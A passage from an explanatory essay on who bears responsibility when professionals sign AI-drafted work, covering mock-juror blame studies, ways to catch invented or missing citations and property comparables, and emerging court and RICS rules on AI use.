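Always holding the signer responsible gives professionals a reason to refuse impossible workloads and saves the lender from having to investigate how the firm organises its staff. These are good reasons for the rule when deciding who should compensate the lender, because the firm or its insurer will usually pay. They are much less persuasive when a regulator is deciding whether to end someone's career. That decision should depend on what the person could realistically have checked and who decided how much time they had.

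### How mock jurors judge professionals who used AI

Researchers have tested how people assign blame by asking them to act as jurors in invented cases, and several of these experiments involve radiologists. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people considered radiologists who had missed an abnormality, such as bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. They judged the radiologist more harshly if an AI system had found the abnormality.

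Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study of 282 participants, published in March 2026. In both versions of the case, AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal and the radiologist wrongly overruled it. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% of participants decided that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result. The patient suffered the same injury in both versions, so participants were giving credit for the extra reading. A surveyor who chooses comparables before opening the AI draft, and keeps a record of them, might receive similar credit.

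According to Penn State, the same researchers had earlier found that mock jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable for agreeing with AI than for disagreeing with it. One of the researchers, Grayson Baird, warned that this discourages radiologists from overruling AI, because a mistaken disagreement will count against them.

The findings on treatment advice are more complicated. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 2,808 people in the United States and Germany, including 248 German doctors. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy and rated, on a seven-point scale, how reasonable the doctor's decision was.

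| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US public | German public |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 |

When the AI recommended the standard dose, people thought it more reasonable to accept the advice than to reject it, and the German doctors agreed. When it recommended an unusual dose, accepting and rejecting the advice received similar ratings. Following the AI therefore gave doctors some protection when its advice matched normal practice, and didn't count against them when the advice was unusual.

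This could encourage professionals to defer to an AI draft, but the comparison has limits. Choosing a dose involves medical judgement, and the radiologists in the first two experiments had wrongly overruled a correct system. Jurors might be less forgiving of a surveyor who signs off on an invented sale, because a lookup would have shown it was false.

### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

People sometimes blame the AI itself, although it can't be sued. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide the fault for two accidents among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. About 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again among the other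 three.

Three participants who judged a case about a leaked manuscript had started with the same division, but reassigned the AI's 15% in different ways.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original division | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant who gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant who increased every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
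| Participant who moved blame to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

In 73% of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user. That figure exaggerates the problem, because it counts every case in which the company didn't absorb all of the AI's blame, including those where blame only rose proportionally. Compared with a proportional increase, blame shifted towards the victim or the user in only 27% of cases. The user received a disproportionate share in 16 of 95 judgements, or about 17%.

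This is modest support for Elish's moral crumple zone. Some participants moved blame onto the nearest human, but most did not. Some of the changes may have had nothing to do with removing the AI, since Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group that answered the same question twice. The participants also decided alone, whereas real jurors discuss a case before reaching a verdict.

Of the four scenarios, the manuscript case is the closest to a professional chain, because the author had entrusted the work to the user, an editor. But the harm was a leak of the author's text, and the editor had not signed an AI draft for someone else to rely on. A signature might lead jurors to give the user a larger share of the blame before anyone tells them that the AI can't be at fault.

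## What reduces the errors that reach clients and third parties?

A firm can try to stop errors before the model drafts, while people review the draft, or after the report has gone out. The simplest early measure is to leave the model fewer facts to supply. Williams lists several options for a lawyer who can't easily verify a draft, including splitting the task and using the tool only for parts the lawyer can check. A surveyor could likewise choose the comparables from the sales register and ask the model only to write the prose. The model might still get a date wrong or add a sale, but the surveyor could check the draft against the chosen list.

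### Looking up each citation and figure

Looking up every source catches errors of commission. Checking the surveyor's three sales at three minutes each adds nine minutes to the report. A lawyer who spent five minutes on each of the 27 citations in *Lacey* would have needed two and a quarter hours.

This method works well for catching invented material. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer caught every wrong figure when it could look up every line. Wilner exposed the false citations in *Lacey* by looking them up, and Mullen exposed the invented insolvency rule the same way.

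The reviewer has to open the source itself. Lawyer A in the Cork case only asked the same AI program again, and it repeated the invented paragraph. Confirming that the source exists isn't enough either, since rule 12.37(5) is real but says something else. Judging whether a source supports the point is the hardest part, and Beck and colleagues' participants missed most of the errors that required this kind of understanding.

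### Searching before reading the draft

Checking the sales listed in the draft won't reveal a cheaper one that it left out. To find that, the surveyor has to do part of the work independently, preferably before seeing the draft. The closest evidence comes from Do and colleagues' small study of beginners describing videos. People who wrote from scratch were more likely to mention the baking powder than people who edited a draft that omitted it.

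Repeating the whole search might take a surveyor six hours. A search limited to recent sales on the same few streets might take 30 minutes and find half of the missing sales. If a check costs c, finds a share s of the errors, and each error that gets through costs L, the check is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above:

c / (sL)

If a missing sale takes up 100 hours of the surveyor's, lender's and buyer's time in total, the short search is worthwhile when more than 1% of drafts are missing a sale. A surveyor who counts only their own ten hours would set the threshold at 10%.

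A firm could also redo a random sample of reports in full. Redoing one in 20 would add an average of 18 minutes per report. This protects only the clients whose reports are in the sample, but it lets the firm estimate how many of the others are wrong. The estimate takes time, because the firm would have to produce about 1,340 reports to sample 67, and all 67 would have to be error-free to show an error rate below 4.5%.

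### Planting errors to measure reviewers

A manager can measure a reviewer's catch rate by putting known errors into some drafts. Suppose the reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors, a catch rate of 60%, and also finds nine genuine errors. If the genuine errors were just as hard to find as the planted ones, the drafts contained about 15 genuine errors, and about six remain.

This is a rough estimate. With 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If the reviewer found 60 out of 100, the range would narrow to between 50% and 70%. Planted errors that are too obvious will also make the estimate too high.

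The method also works for omissions, because the manager can delete a genuine comparable. Litvak did much the same with psychology papers, and many of the experiments on human reviewers also used planted errors, so this is a well-tried way to measure reviewers. It may also make them more careful, since people miss fewer targets when targets are common, but then the measured catch rate would be higher than the reviewer's usual one.

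The manager has to spend time inventing plausible errors and then remove every one before the reports go out. If a fake sale planted by the manager reached a lender, it would do as much damage as one invented by a model.

### A second reviewer who hasn't seen the first review

A second reviewer who can see a trusted colleague's corrections may check less carefully, as Cymek and Manzey found with people inspecting chemical products. In a blind check, the second reviewer gets the original draft without the first reviewer's changes or name. This requires a second full review and can catch both kinds of error, but it will find few omissions unless the second reviewer also searches the register.

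Blind checks also let a firm estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer finds ten errors and the other finds eight, with five in common. The second reviewer found half of the errors that the first one found. If the second reviewer also found half of all the errors, there were 16 in total. The two reviewers found 13 between them, so three remain.

This estimate can be much too low when some errors are hard for everyone to find. In the earlier example of 300 errors, half easy and half hard, each reviewer would find 100, including about 55 that both would find. The firm would estimate that there were about 180 errors in total and that fewer than 40 remained, when 155 actually did. A blind check removes one reason for the second reviewer to relax, but an invented sale that looks plausible to one surveyor will still look plausible to another.

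### Automated checkers

Software can quickly check whether a case or a sale appears in a database. AI checkers also look for other kinds of errors, with mixed results. Williams summarises a test by Liu and colleagues that used legal briefs with planted citation errors. The systems reliably found nonexistent cases and mismatched names, but not wrong page references or misdescribed rulings. The one that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but most of the citations it flagged were correct. AI reviewers also miss omissions, as Litvak's test showed, so the search for missing sales is still necessary when they find no errors.

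### Records and corrections

A record of what the model generated and what someone verified can show the next person what still needs checking, though it doesn't catch errors by itself. If the senior lawyer in *Lacey* had taken a few seconds to mark the outline "AI research, citations not checked", the lawyers at K&L Gates would have known to check the citations.

Records also help people investigate afterwards, as the 59 pages of AI conversations did in the Cork case. Williams cites a New York judge who concluded that draft histories, metadata and prompt logs are the only kind of evidence of AI use now available to courts. An opponent may not always be able to see these records, because another New York court has conditionally protected a litigant's prompts as preparation for trial.

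A reviewer can still write "verified" without checking anything. A firm can make this harder by asking for a detail that the reviewer can get only from the source, such as the reference number of each sale in the register. The court cases show how records help an investigation, but they can't show how many errors records prevent.

If an error comes to light after the report has gone out, the firm can still tell everyone who received it. This works for both kinds of error and takes little effort if the firm kept a list of recipients, though it may prompt a claim. Calling the buyer before the purchase could save £60,000. A year later it's too late to undo the purchase, but a call might still stop another surveyor from reusing the invented sale. The warnings that Lexis and Westlaw put on rulings about fake citations show that publishers can alert later readers on a large scale, though not how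 many readers take notice.

### When editing takes longer than writing

All this checking can cancel out the time an AI draft saves. Researchers at Dartmouth tested this risk by comparing AI-drafted replies with what clinicians would write, using 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. The drafts were often too long, contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, and lacked follow-up questions. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet. A doctor replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

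The researchers concluded that doctors may spend more time editing such drafts than they would spend writing their own replies. They inferred this from how much editing the drafts needed, and have yet to time doctors doing it. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, told Dartmouth that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He thought that a doctor who had to edit 75% of a message might be better off starting again, and guessed that the share needing edits would have to fall below 30% for a substantial benefit.

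There is a limit to how much of a draft a doctor can replace and still save time. Suppose that reading and checking a draft takes a quarter of the time needed to write a reply, and that replacing any part of it takes as long as writing it from scratch. The draft then saves time only if the doctor replaces less than 75% of it. If checking takes 60% of the writing time, as it might for a report full of figures, the limit falls to 40%.

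Better drafts would help reduce these errors. In one study, adapting the AI to the way individual doctors write improved its accuracy by 33% and reduced editing by 26%. But doctors can also save time by checking less, so a hospital that measures only minutes saved can't tell whether the drafts improved or the reviews got worse.

### What courts and professional bodies require

In New York, the duty to check AI-drafted court documents depends partly on the judge. The New York Unified Court System's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026) contains Part 161 of the court rules, in force since 1 June. Part 161 permits AI drafting and states that lawyers and parties should not have to disclose it. The specific duty to check is in an optional model rule attached to Part 161. Where a judge applies that rule, the review that signers certify must establish that the document contains no invented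 cases, statutes or other material.

This certificate covers fabrications but not omissions. Part 161 also excludes material offered as evidence from its definition of a court document, so the model rule would not cover a surveyor's valuation offered as evidence.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, is more flexible. Williams explains that lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do and verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. They can draw on other people's expertise to meet these duties. The opinion also lets them verify less after testing a tool.

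The RICS standard requires much more paperwork. Pullinger and Rowlands explain that a firm using AI for work that matters to the service must record why AI is the most appropriate tool, keep a register of its AI systems, and investigate a supplier's system before buying it. The firm must also update a risk register at least every quarter. The standard doesn't cover technical details for particular kinds of surveying, so valuers have to work out for themselves how to check comparables. Ward (2026) writes in *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies* that RICS will review the standard regularly.

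In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil court procedure, published its final recommendations on AI in October 2026. They followed a consultation that began in February with the council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026). The council wants a new practice direction, a set of instructions that supplements the court rules, to clarify lawyers' existing responsibility for the accuracy of AI-assisted work and the penalties for misuse. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the council rejected a general duty on lawyers to declare AI use in their written arguments or to name their tools. Carolino's *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (2026) reports that it also decided against requiring the court's permission to use AI.

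The council recommends stricter rules for evidence. Witnesses of fact, who describe what they saw or did, would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements. Experts could use AI for the substance of their evidence but would have to disclose it. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) explains that an expert's declaration would need enough detail for the court and the other side to test the evidence. For example, a surveyor giving expert evidence on a house's value would have to explain how a model contributed to the valuation.

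These are still recommendations, and a separate committee would have to write the practice direction. But judges can already act on their own. In November 2026, a UK judge told expert witnesses to be open about their AI use (So, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*, 2026). Earlier that year, a tax tribunal imposed stricter verification requirements after finding mistakes in case summaries that AI had clearly prepared (Hill Dickinson, *Professional negligence*, 2026).

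### Rules without failure rates

Williams, who works at a New York appeal court, criticises rules like these for prescribing review without evidence of how the tools fail. To decide how much to check, a lawyer needs to know how often a tool gets a particular task wrong, how serious the errors are, and how likely a reviewer is to notice them. Existing studies of legal AI measure how often particular products fail, but not the other two.

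Williams argues that institutions fill this gap with training, checklists and approval procedures. New York's state bar association acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks were not available, yet its ethics guidelines tell lawyers to vet tools for reliability. Other guidance tells legal aid organisations to work out their own error rates. They have little money or expertise for the task, and their results would be hard to compare and go out of date as the models changed.

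The RICS standard has a similar gap. It requires a firm to record the likelihood and probable impact of each risk, but not how likely a surveyor is to notice an error. The firm also has to judge each risk's likelihood from whatever information it can get.

One reply is that lawyers don't need any of these figures to check citations. A brief contains a limited number of citations, so a lawyer can look up every one. If this catches nearly all the invented cases, very few will remain whether the tool invents 1% of its citations or 30%. Williams accepts that citation checking is a defined task with adequate tools. Under New York's model rule, signers have to certify only that a document contains nothing fabricated, so they can already do most of what the rule requires.

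The reply also weakens one of Williams's examples. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 Mississippi case, a lawyer filed documents containing hallucinations even though the firm's written policy required independent verification. Williams objects that the policy didn't specify how much verification the tool and task required. But to catch invented cases, a lawyer should check every case cited. A published error rate might have made the danger clearer, but the main problem was that the lawyer didn't follow the policy.

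Williams's criticism is much stronger for omissions and misread rulings. A lawyer can't tell from a few lookups whether a brief has missed an important case, so they have to decide when to stop searching, and for that they need to know how often the tool leaves things out. A lawyer who wants to verify less, as Opinion 512 allows, needs to know this too.

Courts have accepted document-sorting software for more than a decade because researchers have measured how well it works. Open-ended drafting is harder to measure, but firms could get better evidence by planting the same errors in similar drafts and pooling the results. This would at least show which errors reviewers tend to miss.

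### Checking the surveyor's report

Suppose the surveyor starts again with the house from the earlier examples. Before asking for a draft, the surveyor spends 30 minutes searching the register for similar sales nearby and lists them. This search will probably find the cheaper sale on the same street. The surveyor then gives the model the list and the inspection notes, and tells it to use no other sales.

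The draft comes back with a comparable that isn't on the list. It could be a real sale that the surveyor missed, so the surveyor checks the register but finds no entry. Very recent sales may not be registered yet, so the surveyor should either confirm the sale with the estate agent or leave it out.

The table compares the checks that the surveyor could use. The times are invented.

| Check | Time | Would it find the invented sale? | Would it find the missing sale? |
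|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the draft carefully | 8 minutes | Probably not | No |
| Asking the model to confirm its sales | 1 minute | Not reliably | Not reliably |
| Looking up all three comparables | 9 minutes | Yes | No |
| Searching the register before drafting | 30 minutes | Yes, if the surveyor compares the draft with the list | Probably |
| Blind valuation by a colleague | Up to 6 hours | Probably, because the two valuations would differ | Probably |

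A surveyor with time for only one check should look up the comparables. If each undetected invented sale wastes 100 hours of people's time in total, spending nine minutes per draft on lookups is worthwhile even if only one draft in 600 contains an invented sale. The blind valuation is too expensive for every report, but a firm could use it for unusual houses, large loans and a random sample of ordinary reports.

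After deleting the invented sale, the surveyor has to value the house again using the verified sales, because the £400,000 valuation depended on the invented one. The new figure should be close to £340,000. The surveyor should also recheck everything else the model supplied, unlike the lawyers in *Lacey*, who fixed only the two citations that Wilner had asked about.

Before signing, the surveyor writes down the register's reference number for each sale and saves the AI draft with the file. The file also lists the lender and the buyer as recipients, so the surveyor can contact both if someone finds another mistake before the purchase goes through.
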